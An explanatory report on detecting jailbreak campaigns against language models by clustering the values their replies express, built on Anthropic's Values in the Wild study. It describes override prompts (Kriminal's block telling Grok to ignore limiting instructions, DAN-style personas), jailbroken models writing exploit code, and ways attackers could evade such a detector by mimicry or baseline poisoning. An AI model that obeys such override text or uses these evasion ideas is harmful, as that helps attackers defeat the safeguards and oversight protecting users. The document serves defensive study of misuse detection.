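# Detecting jailbreak campaigns by clustering the values a language model expresses

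## What is a jailbreak campaign, and what would it mean to detect one by clustering?

Clustering by expressed values is a proposed way for a company that runs a language model to find people who are getting around its safeguards. Software labels each of the model's replies with the values it shows, such as "clarity" or "dominance", and groups labels with similar meanings. Most groups will be unremarkable, but a few may contain values that the company tried to train out of the model. The conversations behind those groups are worth reviewing because someone may have tricked the model into answering that way.

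In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) clustered the values expressed in replies from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and passed some possible jailbreaks to the company's safety teams. The rare clusters included "dominance" and "amorality", according to Anthropic's accompanying blog post, also titled *Values in the wild*. But the study aimed to map Claude's values, and noticing a few strange conversations in the process is different from detecting an organised group of attackers.

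### Deployed models and their safeguards

A language model produces text in reply to text. Once a company deploys it, people use it through a chat site or app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other firms connect their software to the model for a fee. Each API request includes a key, a secret string of characters that links it to a customer's account. A firm that builds a product this way usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Most system prompts are mundane and tell the model to act as, for example, an airline's help desk.

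The safeguards come in layers. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are models trained or prompted to label a message or conversation as harmful or harmless, run alongside it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that can block a reply during the conversation, as well as later analysis of traffic for patterns of misuse. Value clustering belongs with that later analysis. Because it needs many finished conversations, it cannot stop the replies it analyzes and can only help the company act against whoever elicited them.

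A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes it produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it similarly in its glossary of attacks on AI, and counts jailbreaks among attacks by the system's own user. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. No company claims to have shut them all out, and Anthropic suspects that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider." If some attacks will always get through, it makes sense to look for the ones that did.

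### From one jailbreak to a campaign

A person can jailbreak a model without running a campaign. In June 2026 Anthropic responded to a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The jailbreak was consequential, but it was a research finding that led to a fix, not a campaign. Someone who copies a trick from a forum, gets a single shocking answer and stops isn't running a campaign either.

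A jailbreak campaign is the repeated use of the same or related jailbreaks by one actor or a connected group, often over many accounts. This is possible because a jailbreak is usually just text, so one skilled person can write it and any number of unskilled people can paste it. A draft severity scale from Anthropic accounts for this by scoring a technique higher if attackers can easily get it, and higher still if turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill.

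Kriminal, a subscription chatbot for criminals, is an example of this business. ThreatDown, Malwarebytes' business security arm, analyzed the service in August 2026. The site advertises an AI with no filters. Plans range from a free tier to $99 a month, and paid access starts at $12.99 for about 200 messages. Customers can buy dossiers on people or help with writing exploits. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, Kriminal has no model of its own. It forwards customers' requests to legitimate AI companies, chiefly xAI, which makes Grok, and sells the answers. It adds the same block of text to every request, telling the model to ignore any instruction that would limit its output.

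SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that two separate methods link Kriminal to Grok. The code of Kriminal's website lists xAI as the main engine, next to a link to xAI's billing page, and the chatbot itself answered that it was Grok 4 when ThreatDown asked it to drop its persona. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so the two agree on the company but not on the model. The code also lists Claude for long documents, but nothing else confirms that, and the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access. Kriminal's claim of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages comes from its own dashboard. Even if it is true, that is about eight messages per user, which is few for a service whose cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month.

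Grok's terms of use forbid jailbreaking and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When that report was published, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

An account is a poor stand-in for an actor, because one attacker can use many accounts and many people can use one. Kriminal's customers need no account with xAI, so hundreds of strangers could look to xAI like a single busy business. Researchers at Sophos have seen sellers on underground forums offer shared accounts and brokered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key during a break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The same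 report covers several sets of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. They had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic still judged them to be parts of one operation.

Kriminal would be easy to catch if the same block of text really does arrive with every request, because a plain text search would find it as soon as somebody at the AI company knew what to search for. Security researchers call this signature detection, which means flagging whatever matches a known attack. Value clustering is closer to anomaly detection, which flags whatever departs from normal behaviour and needs no examples of attacks. It would be useful against a campaign that nobody has identified yet, or one whose operators constantly reword their prompt while the model's replies keep the same character.

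### How a computer groups values

An expressed value is a normative consideration stated or shown in a model's reply, such as "transparency" or "dominance". The term describes only the text of the reply, not what goes on inside the model.

To group such labels, a computer first converts each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Each list can be treated as a point, and texts with similar meanings have points that lie close together. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. k-means clustering then sorts the points into k groups, a number the analyst chooses in advance. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until no point changes group.

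Here are six labels with toy embeddings and k set to two. The starting centres are deliberately bad, with group A at "clarity" and group B right beside it at "accuracy".

| Label | Toy embedding | Group after first pass | Group after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| clarity | (1, 1) | A | A |
| thoroughness | (1, 2) | A | A |
| accuracy | (2, 1) | B | A |
| transparency | (2, 2) | B | A |
| dominance | (8, 7) | B | B |
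| amorality | (7, 9) | B | B |

On the first pass, "dominance" and "amorality" are assigned to group B along with two harmless labels, "accuracy" and "transparency", because B's centre is slightly closer than A's. Each centre then moves to the average of its group, A's to (1, 1.5) and B's to (4.75, 4.75). "Accuracy" and "transparency" are now much closer to A's centre, so they switch to group A, and the centres move to (1.5, 1.5) and (7.5, 8). A third pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops with the two unpleasant values in a group of their own.

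The grouping can depend on where the centres start. An example in Penn State's online statistics notes splits the numbers 0.1, 0.6, 1.2, 2.6, 3.7 and 5.6 into two groups. If the centres start at 2 and 5, 2.6 ends up with the small numbers. If they start at 0.8 and 3.8, it ends up with the large ones. The second grouping is slightly better because the total squared distance from the points to their centres, which the method tries to minimise, is 5.21 rather than 5.31. But there was no way to tell beforehand which start would give the better result. Similarly, a label like "assertiveness", which falls somewhere between "confidence" and "dominance", could end up grouped with either one depending on the starting centres.

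Two other limits matter more for catching attackers. First, k-means with k set to two always returns two groups, even on a day without attacks, and it doesn't mark either group as bad. A person or another model has to read the groups and decide. Second, the method in this example groups words by meaning, so it puts "dominance" beside "amorality". The analyst can't learn from these groups whether the people behind those conversations know of each other.

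### Messages, conversations, accounts and clusters

"Detecting a jailbreak" can mean flagging any of four things, and they call for different responses.

The smallest unit is a message, a single request or reply. A classifier can flag it within moments and block it. The next is a conversation, the whole exchange between a user and the model. Harm can build up over many turns that each look innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says of violence that one message may seem harmless while a pattern within a conversation, or across several conversations, does not.

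An account covers everything done through one login or API key. A company can warn or ban an account's user, and OpenAI says it may also ban that user's other accounts. Some misuse is visible only when an account's requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of automated influence operations, where each request might pass for ordinary writing work. To find these operations, Anthropic has a model summarise an account's individual interactions, then examines the summaries together.

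A cluster is a group of similar conversations, or of similar labels together with the conversations that carry them. It can include conversations from any number of accounts, so it might reveal a campaign spread over hundreds of logins. Anthropic has used a clustering tool, described in *Clio* (2024), to look for "coordinated misuse that is invisible at the individual conversation level".

A cluster around "dominance" might contain traffic from one coordinated group, from fifty unconnected users who found the same trick, or from many people writing fantasy villains. An analyst has to examine the accounts in the cluster and find something that links them, such as a shared prompt or payment method, before calling it a campaign. Any ban would also have to apply to individual accounts rather than to the cluster.

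### Counting hits and false alarms

Any detector will miss some attacks and flag some harmless cases. Suppose a company checks 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are jailbreaks, though jailbreaks may be far rarer in practice.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. People often confuse the last two. This detector flags only one in twenty harmless conversations, but more than three quarters of its alarms are false because harmless conversations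 far outnumber attacks.

All four numbers depend on what the company is counting. If the 18,400 messages in Kriminal's own figure all went through a single xAI account, the company could count them as 18,400 attacks or, counting by account, as one. A detector that flagged half of those messages would have a detection rate of 50% by message and, if half is enough to flag the account, 100% by account.

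### Three questions for the method

Whether clustering expressed values can detect jailbreak campaigns depends on the answers to three questions. If any answer is no, the method would be less useful for catching organised attackers, though it might still catch careless ones.

1. Do jailbreaks change the values that a model expresses? They need not. A model that someone has tricked into tracing a victim's assets may do it in the patient, orderly manner it brings to a tax return, and the labels would then be "thoroughness" and "analytical rigor", two of the most common in Claude's ordinary traffic.

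2. Do the changed values stand out from harmless traffic? Role-play and crime fiction can produce "dominance" with no jailbreak at all. Rarity is weak evidence too, since plenty of harmless values are rare. "Filial piety" is one of the uncommon values that Huang and colleagues found.

3. Does the signal survive once attackers know about it? They could try mimicry, which means changing an attack so that the detector sees it as normal, for instance by telling the model to sound warm and responsible while it does the forbidden thing. Or they could try baseline poisoning: feeding the detector chosen data so that its picture of normal behaviour shifts, perhaps with thousands of innocent chats full of domineering characters. Mimicry looks like the cheaper of the two. Kriminal's operators add one block of text to every request, so a new line in that block would be enough to try a change of tone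 on all their customers at once.

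## How are a model's expressed values extracted and clustered, and what did the first study find?

For the original study, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, from 18 to 25 February 2025. The users were on the Free and Pro plans, and 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample excluded API traffic, so it would have missed a business reselling Claude's answers through an API key.

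To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Claude models to read these conversations and worked only with the totals.

### Choosing the conversations

Someone who asks for the capital of France wants a fact, and the answer says little about anyone's values. So the researchers first had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each conversation on a four-level scale. These examples come from their instructions to it:

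| Level | Example request | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | "What's the capital of France?" | No |
| 2. Mostly objective | "Debug this function" | No |
| 3. Mostly subjective | "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" | Yes |
| 4. Purely subjective | "Should I become a vegetarian?" | Yes |

Filtering left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers checked the filter on 90 conversations. It correctly kept or excluded 97.8% of them and gave 94.4% exactly the right level. The paper's main text cites 94% accuracy, which seems to be the exact-level figure.

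The filter makes sense for mapping Claude's values, but it could remove some of the best evidence of jailbreaks. "Explain how photosynthesis works" is a level 2 request, and a jailbreak that asks how a nerve agent works seeks the same kind of answer. A request to fix exploit code closely resembles "Debug this function". Some attacks would pass the filter, since questions about how to design a system are at level 3, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks it removed. A company building a detector could skip the filter if it were willing to label more than twice as many conversations.

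### Turning a conversation into labels

Next, the researchers gave each remaining transcript to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked which values the AI had shown. They told it to look for places where the AI endorsed the user's values, made its own choices about framing, raised considerations the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. Sonnet wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then either a list of labels of one to four words each or "none".

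Sonnet had no preset list of values to choose from, so a label like "amorality" can turn up without anyone having thought to look for it. This is useful for finding unknown attacks.

The paper includes two worked examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user pressed the chatbot to prove that Islam forbids foreign-exchange trading. The chatbot presented both sides and suggested asking a scholar, and Sonnet labeled the values in its reply "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In the other, a user wanted shorter product titles for plastic chilies and fake cakes, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Those four labels would fit almost any competent reply, including one to a criminal.

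Each list of values covers a whole conversation. The lists averaged four values, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. Because the lists are so short, if a long conversation turns bad near the end, its list may leave out the values expressed in the last few replies.

Sonnet produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%, but most labels were very rare.

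Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and judged them correct in 79 (98.8%). That is a good result, but the reviewers were judging whether Sonnet's answer was reasonable, which is a weaker test than whether they would choose the same labels independently. Huang and colleagues also didn't test how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

More importantly for jailbreaks, a random sample of 80 conversations would almost never include a label that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. The 98.8% figure is therefore evidence that Sonnet can recognise common values such as "helpfulness" and "clarity", but it provides almost no evidence about whether "dominance" was the right label for the conversations that received it.

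The reviewers also had trouble judging text that Claude writes on request, such as whether "religious devotion" counts as Claude's value when it writes a prayer for a user. They found this harder to decide for real-world material such as marketing copy than for short stories. In a second prompt, used to find only values that Claude stated outright, the researchers told Sonnet to ignore text that was only as value-laden as the user's request required. The main prompt had no such rule, so a tyrant's speech in a screenplay could be labeled "dominance".

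### Turning labels into groups

The researchers converted the 3,307 labels to embeddings and used k-means to cluster them by meaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku helped turn these clusters into a list of broader categories without duplicates. The procedure then assigned each label to the best-fitting category and renamed each category to match its contents. Repeating these steps gave 266 categories, then 26, then 5. The researchers then reviewed every category by hand and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong.

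The five top groups were practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Practical values, such as efficiency and quality, made up 31.4% of all the values Claude expressed. Epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up another 22.2%.

k-means does less here than the word "clustering" might suggest. It drafts the neighbourhoods, but later steps decide where each label goes. It also sorts labels and not conversations. "Helpfulness" has about 72,000 conversations behind it and "dominance" has very few, yet each is a single point.

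### Linking values to tasks

Huang and colleagues also wanted to know which values went with which tasks. They built a table with values as rows and tasks as columns, and compared the count in each cell with the count they would expect if the value and the task were unrelated. The measure they used is the adjusted Pearson residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_row) × (1 − p_col))

O is the observed count. E is the expected count, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the table total. The two p terms are the row's and column's shares of the table total. A residual near zero means the value and the task occur together about as often as they would by chance.

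Here is an invented cell, counting each conversation once for simplicity. Suppose that 31 of the 308,210 conversations have the label "dominance", 3,000 involve a certain kind of role-play, and 10 are in both sets. Then:

- E = 31 × 3,000 / 308,210 ≈ 0.302
- p_row = 31 / 308,210 ≈ 0.0001
- p_col = 3,000 / 308,210 ≈ 0.0097
- r = (10 − 0.302) / √(0.302 × 0.9999 × 0.9903) ≈ 17.7

The researchers treated residuals above 4.33 as significant. They set the threshold this high because they were testing thousands of values at once. In the real data, "historical accuracy" and discussions of controversial historical events had a residual of 24.55. In the invented cell, even three shared conversations would give a residual of 4.9, but significance tests are unreliable when the expected count is as small as it is there.

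Once an analyst has found a suspicious label, residuals could show which tasks to look at first. But a high residual only means that a value and a task occur together more often than expected by chance. If the role-play in the example were a popular game about warlords, the residual would be just as high.

### The possible jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues considered some of the rare labels undesirable, including "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality". Each occurred in less than 0.16% of the 308,210 sampled conversations (about 490), and most in about 0.01% (about 31). The labels also tended to occur in particular tasks.

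The researchers did not publish how many conversations they passed on to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, what the teams concluded about them, or the method's precision. They also did not publish a detection rate, which would require knowing how many jailbreaks in the sample had ordinary labels.

In their blog post, Huang and colleagues called jailbreaks "the most likely explanation" for the strange values. Saffron Huang, the lead author, stressed to VentureBeat that there were few such cases and said the team believed jailbreaks were behind them. This is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic trains Claude not to behave this way, but fiction and labelling mistakes could account for some of the 31.

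In the version of the paper from COLM 2025, a conference on language models, Huang and colleagues describe the values as "rare but concerning" and move the residual formula to an appendix. They report the same numbers and add no detection figures, so the question remains open.

It is also unclear how much clustering contributed to the discovery. The blog post refers to "rare clusters" of values, but the paper credits the study of individual values and refers to "outlier" labels. Rarity alone can't have singled these labels out, because about 2,480 labels, three quarters of the total, each occurred less than 0.04% of the time, and most of those are as innocuous as "architectural clarity". Somebody had to see "amorality" and recognise it as something Anthropic didn't want.

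So the pipeline probably helped most by turning 308,210 conversations into a list short enough for people to read. A company could automate the last step by having a model score each label for how undesirable it is, then counting the worst ones every day. That would be a watch list of bad values, closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection, and it wouldn't need k-means.

### How k-means can hide a rare label

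Relying on the groups could even make a rare label harder to find. In the earlier six-label example, k-means put "dominance" and "amorality" in a group of their own, but they made up a third of the labels there and would be a tiny minority in real data.

Imagine labels placed along a line. Fifty ordinary labels sit at 0, another fifty sit at 4, and two sinister ones sit at 10. With k set to two, there are two sensible ways to divide them:

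| Grouping | Total squared distance to centres |
|---|---|
| Labels at 0 / labels at 4 and 10 | 69 |
| Labels at 0 and 4 / labels at 10 | 400 |

k-means favours the first grouping because its total is smaller, and this buries the sinister labels among fifty ordinary ones. They are far from the centre of their group, but there are only two of them, so they add little to the total. Splitting up the hundred ordinary labels saves much more.

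Researchers in other fields have encountered the same problem. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes how the centre of a small cluster can move into a large one. *Clustering* (2018) notes that k-means may split a dense group of points while grouping distant points together.

One remedy is to use more groups. With k set to three, the sinister labels in the example get their own group and the total falls to zero. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends starting with many more groups than the data contain and merging them afterwards. Another remedy is to use a different algorithm. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used a method called k-center instead of k-means to pick a varied subset from a huge pool of test questions, because k-center ensures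 that the subset includes outliers.

Whether an analyst can spot a jailbreak campaign also depends on which level of the hierarchy they monitor. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchy, the 266 groups contain about 12 labels each on average, and the 26 groups contain about 127. At four values per conversation, Claude expressed about 1.2 million values in the sample, or roughly 47,000 for each of the 26 groups. If a campaign doubled the count for "dominance" from 31 to 62, an average group at that level would grow by less than 0.1%, and an analyst monitoring only the group would miss the change.

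Small groups of near-synonyms could still be useful because Sonnet invents its labels freely. It might describe similar replies as "dominance" in one conversation, "domination" in another and "control over others" in a third. Adding up the counts for these labels might reveal a rise that is too small to notice in any one of them.

### Limits of the data

Some of the limits that Huang and colleagues acknowledge matter more for catching attackers than for their own purpose. They had only one week of data, so they couldn't tell whether 31 conversations was normal for "dominance" or a sudden increase. A campaign might stand out mainly through such an increase.

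The privacy rules were a bigger obstacle because the system discarded any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which could erase a small campaign completely. Sampling makes this more likely. If the researchers had sampled one conversation in twenty, a campaign of 100 conversations would have left about five in the data, before the subjectivity filter removed any.

The system also gave the researchers only group totals, not the attributes of individual conversations. By default, they could compare only two features at a time, such as values and tasks. The published data therefore can't show whether the "dominance" conversations came from one account or from 31 unrelated people. To find a campaign, the safety teams would have needed another way to trace the conversations to accounts.

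Another problem is that Claude is judging Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues worry that a model trained to be helpful may find helpfulness too readily in transcripts. They also suggest that the same training might make Claude a better judge, since it may understand the principles behind the replies. The worry seems more serious for jailbreaks, because a charitable judge could label a harmful but polite answer "thoroughness" without recording the harm.

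### Every model has its own normal

The values a model usually expresses vary by model, so a detector that looks for unusual values needs a baseline for each one. Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations from the original sample with conversations that two other Claude models had from 27 February to 6 March 2025. The table gives the share of subjective conversations in which each value appeared.

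| Value | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 24.0% | 22.3% | 10.5% |
| professionalism | 22.8% | 21.5% | 16.3% |
| transparency | 18.2% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| clarity | 16.6% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

The two Sonnet models share eight of their ten most common values. Claude 3 Opus differs more from them, and its top ten includes "harm prevention" and "ethical boundaries", which neither Sonnet model has in its top ten.

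Part of the difference arose because people used Opus more for academic papers and fiction. But it remained when the researchers compared similar tasks. In creative writing, the share of "authenticity" was 8.9% for Opus and 2.3% for the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet.

Even the modest difference between the Sonnets is large compared with the jailbreak signal. The drop in "transparency" from 18.2% to 15.0% is about 9,600 conversations in a sample of 300,000. A detector that measured overall change from last month's values would probably raise an alarm whenever Anthropic released a model. A watch list of bad labels would work better, though a new model might write darker fiction and so change the normal rate of "dominance".

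A new or rarely used model also provides little data. The Opus sample contained only 9,218 subjective conversations, so a label with a frequency of 0.01% would appear in about one of them, and the privacy rules would remove it.

The differences between companies appear even larger. Zhang and colleagues used Huang's taxonomy to generate more than 410,000 questions that force a choice between two values, such as whether an internet provider should charge poor areas less. They asked twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI these questions. Claude 4 Opus then identified the values that distinguished each model's answers, and the researchers matched these to the 26 groups.

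Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". For some groups of values, such as "business effectiveness", one model expressed them 4.5 times as often as another. These figures probably exaggerate the differences in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions on which the models' answers differed most. They also note that their list of values came from Claude's traffic and that Claude models did most of the judging. Still, a company couldn't apply Claude's list of normal values unchanged to another model.

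Later work has reused parts of the method. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses a similar open-ended prompt to extract values from conversations. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the taxonomy, narrowed to values that suit the task, to study how models argue about everyday moral dilemmas. It, too, cautions that the taxonomy reflects one family of models.

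Anthropic's own follow-up is the closest thing to a repeat of the first study. According to The Decoder, it covers 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026, split evenly among three newer Claude models and 20 languages. The even split makes the models easier to compare, but the totals don't represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic found thousands of separate values too unwieldy, so it reduced them to a few broad axes based on which values tend to appear together. For example, "warm" replies are often "encouraging" as well. These axes are useful for comparing models and languages, but 31 strange conversations would be easy to miss because they would barely move an average along any axis.

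## Which jailbreaks change the values a model expresses?

A count of "dominance" and its synonyms can only reveal jailbreaks that make the model sound dominant, and many jailbreaks have no need to.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the attack, meaning how someone asks, from the hazard, meaning the harm they ask for. An attacker can use role-play to seek almost anything, from hate speech to weapons instructions. The benchmark also judges whether a reply legitimises harm and whether it enables harm. Praise for cruelty expresses a harmful value, while working instructions for a poison may express only competence, so value labels should detect legitimising far more easily than enabling.

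Four kinds of conversation matter for detection: jailbreaks that change the model's voice, jailbreaks that seek technical content, failed jailbreaks, and harmless conversations in which the model expresses the same values as in an attack.

### Jailbreaks that change the model's voice

Persona jailbreaks tell the model to become a character who ignores the rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online and sorted them into families by wording. The oldest large family turns ChatGPT into an unrestricted alter ego called DAN. Another demands profanity in every sentence. A third, which the researchers named "Anarchy", tends to elicit unethical or amoral replies, which could easily be labeled "amorality". Persona jailbreaks like these should be among the easiest for value clustering to find.

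Even persona jailbreaks may not always show up in the value labels. One family of these prompts asks for two characters, one who answers normally and one who always says the opposite. Since each conversation gets only a few labels, they could capture the normal character's values and miss the other's. A persona may also get the model to comply without changing the values it expresses, if the model accepts the role and then answers in its usual tone.

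A jailbreak can also change the values a model expresses without giving the attacker anything useful. ChatGPT wrote a series of campaign emails aimed at different demographic groups when Shen and colleagues asked directly. When they added a jailbreak, it stayed in character and refused: "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns." A value detector might well flag that reply, although the jailbreak had made the model less helpful to the attacker.

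### Jailbreaks for technical content

A jailbreak that elicits technical content may not change the values the model expresses. Huang and colleagues didn't test their method on known jailbreaks, so this is an inference from how the method works, but their figures for ordinary software tasks support it. The most common values in those conversations were "helpfulness", "thoroughness", "clarity" and "technical excellence", and a reply containing malicious code could be labeled with all four.

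Users also reveal little about their values in software conversations. Sonnet labeled the values that users stated outright and judged how Claude responded to them. It found no clear user values to respond to in 70.3% of software conversations, compared with 12.1% in creative writing. Someone who wants exploit code has no reason to say that they value breaking rules.

The subjectivity filter might also remove many of these conversations before Sonnet could label them. It is told to treat a reply as objective if definitive standards can settle whether it is right, so it would probably remove harmful answers most often when they resemble a working recipe.

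Harmful replies can sound ordinary outside technical subjects too. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policies restricted at the time. Averaged over six models, the jailbreaks succeeded most often for political lobbying (85.5%) and legal opinions (79.4%). The natural label for a competent lobbying email is "professionalism", which is already one of Claude's most common values.

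The form of the attack also affects which values a model expresses. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, two groups of attacks had the highest average success rates: role-play and template jailbreaks, and "wrappers and schemas", which put the request inside a structured format. A reply that fills in a structured format has little room for a persona, so wrappers and schemas probably produce a much weaker value signal than role-play and template jailbreaks.

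### Failed attempts

When Claude refuses a request, the values it expresses shift towards caution. Sonnet judged that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the subjective conversations, or about 9,200, and mildly resisted them in another 2.4%. In the strongly resisted conversations, users disproportionately expressed "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism". Elsewhere in the results, Claude responded to "rule-breaking" with "harm prevention" and "ethical integrity". Huang and colleagues found that these exchanges typically involved attempts to get harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques.

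That is about 300 times as many conversations as a typical sinister label covers, so an attacker who is still testing prompts might be easier to find among refusals. But a finished jailbreak that works every time would produce no refusals.

Refusals are also a messy category. The most common pairing in strongly resisted conversations was a user who valued "creative freedom" and a reply that expressed "ethical boundaries", but Claude often strongly supported "creative freedom" too, and many of those users may have been novelists. Strong resistance also varied by model, occurring in 2.1% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.5% with Claude 3 Opus. Human reviewers agreed with Sonnet's judgments about resistance and support in 90.0% of the conversations they checked, the lowest agreement for any of the features.

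Huang and colleagues instructed Sonnet to choose "strong resistance" if the AI refused "at any point". But some attackers keep pushing after a refusal and eventually succeed, a pattern that *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes among the jailbreaks used to train a detector. Under Huang and colleagues' instructions, such a conversation would count as resistance, and its list of values might include "harm prevention", even though the user got what they wanted.

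### Harmless conversations that show the same values

A tyrant in a novel can be as domineering as any jailbroken persona. Shen and colleagues found a similar overlap when they plotted embeddings of prompts. Most jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless ones about games, players and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. The researchers concluded that this closeness makes the two hard to tell apart by meaning. Replies might be easier to separate than prompts, since a jailbroken reply may contain real instructions where a story contains only bluster. But a value label such as "dominance" would not capture that difference, because it describes the attitude and not the instructions.

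Debate practice creates the same difficulty, because users often ask a model to argue for something it wouldn't otherwise endorse. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scored how strongly models expressed ten broad values when prompted to take a favourable, neutral or unfavourable perspective. These are its scores for "power", the closest of the ten to "dominance":

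| Model | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 2.42 | −1.41 | −1.91 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.63 | −1.77 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.6 | −0.42 | −1.95 | −1.98 |

All three models expressed "power" more when prompted to favour it, without any safeguard having to fail. Gemini-3's score for "power" was one of its lower ones under neutral prompts and its highest under favourable prompts. Huang and colleagues found a related problem when Claude wrote persuasive text such as social media posts. Sonnet too often judged that Claude strongly supported the user's values when Claude was only writing what the user had asked for.

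Authorised red-teaming, in which people attack a model with permission to find its weaknesses, is harder still to distinguish from a real campaign. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, many combining several techniques. The 2025 version of the paper reports that role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks, and that it usually involved asking the model to act as another AI. A company that saw 48 people use related tricks on one model within a short time could reasonably suspect a campaign, and would need to know who they were to learn that they were doing coursework.

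### Do the labels follow the user or the safeguards?

If the model mostly repeats the user's values, "dominance" in a reply may reflect the request more than a broken safeguard. Huang and colleagues measured this repetition, which they call mirroring, in a separate sample of 641,900 subjective conversations from 27 February to 6 March 2025. When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed a value with the same label in 20.1% of conversations where it was supportive, 15.3% where it reframed the user's concern, 9.2% where it mildly resisted, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted.

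The labels clearly follow the user to some extent, and the 20.1% mirroring rate probably understates how much, because it counts only identical labels. A user's "control" and a reply's "dominance" wouldn't count. The rate is far higher for some values. When users expressed "professionalism", Claude did too in 69.1% of conversations. But the ten most-mirrored values are all benign, and Huang and colleagues gave no figure for "dominance" or "amorality".

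The user's values nearly disappear from the reply when Claude refuses, but part of the fall from 20.1% to 1.2% follows from how the instructions define strong resistance. They describe it as promoting values opposed to the user's, so a conversation in which Claude repeated the user's values would rarely be labelled strong resistance. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the labels also track the safeguards.

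Still, mirroring suggests that pairs of user and AI values would be a better signal than the AI's values alone. If a user expresses "rule-breaking" and Claude does too, Claude has probably gone along with the request. Counting these pairs, which the original system could already do, would separate successful jailbreaks from many failed ones. It wouldn't separate a jailbreak from a request for help with a crime novel, because Claude goes along with both. It would also miss users who state no values, and Sonnet found no explicit user values in 54.9% of the conversations.

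### How common is each kind?

The large collections of jailbreaks sort them by wording, tactic or toxicity, none of which corresponds closely to the values a model expresses. The collections give a rough idea of the mix of jailbreaks, but each has its own gaps.

Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. They then measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one jailbreak into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. This produced 131 "communities", of which only 11 had nine or more prompts.

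Characters, paired roles and fictional worlds recur in those 11, which suggests that jailbreaks likely to change the model's voice are common among the prompts people share. But people share entertaining prompts as well as useful ones, and the collection doesn't show how often people used each one. The collection is also old, and after an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts the researchers tested succeeded less than 10% of the time.

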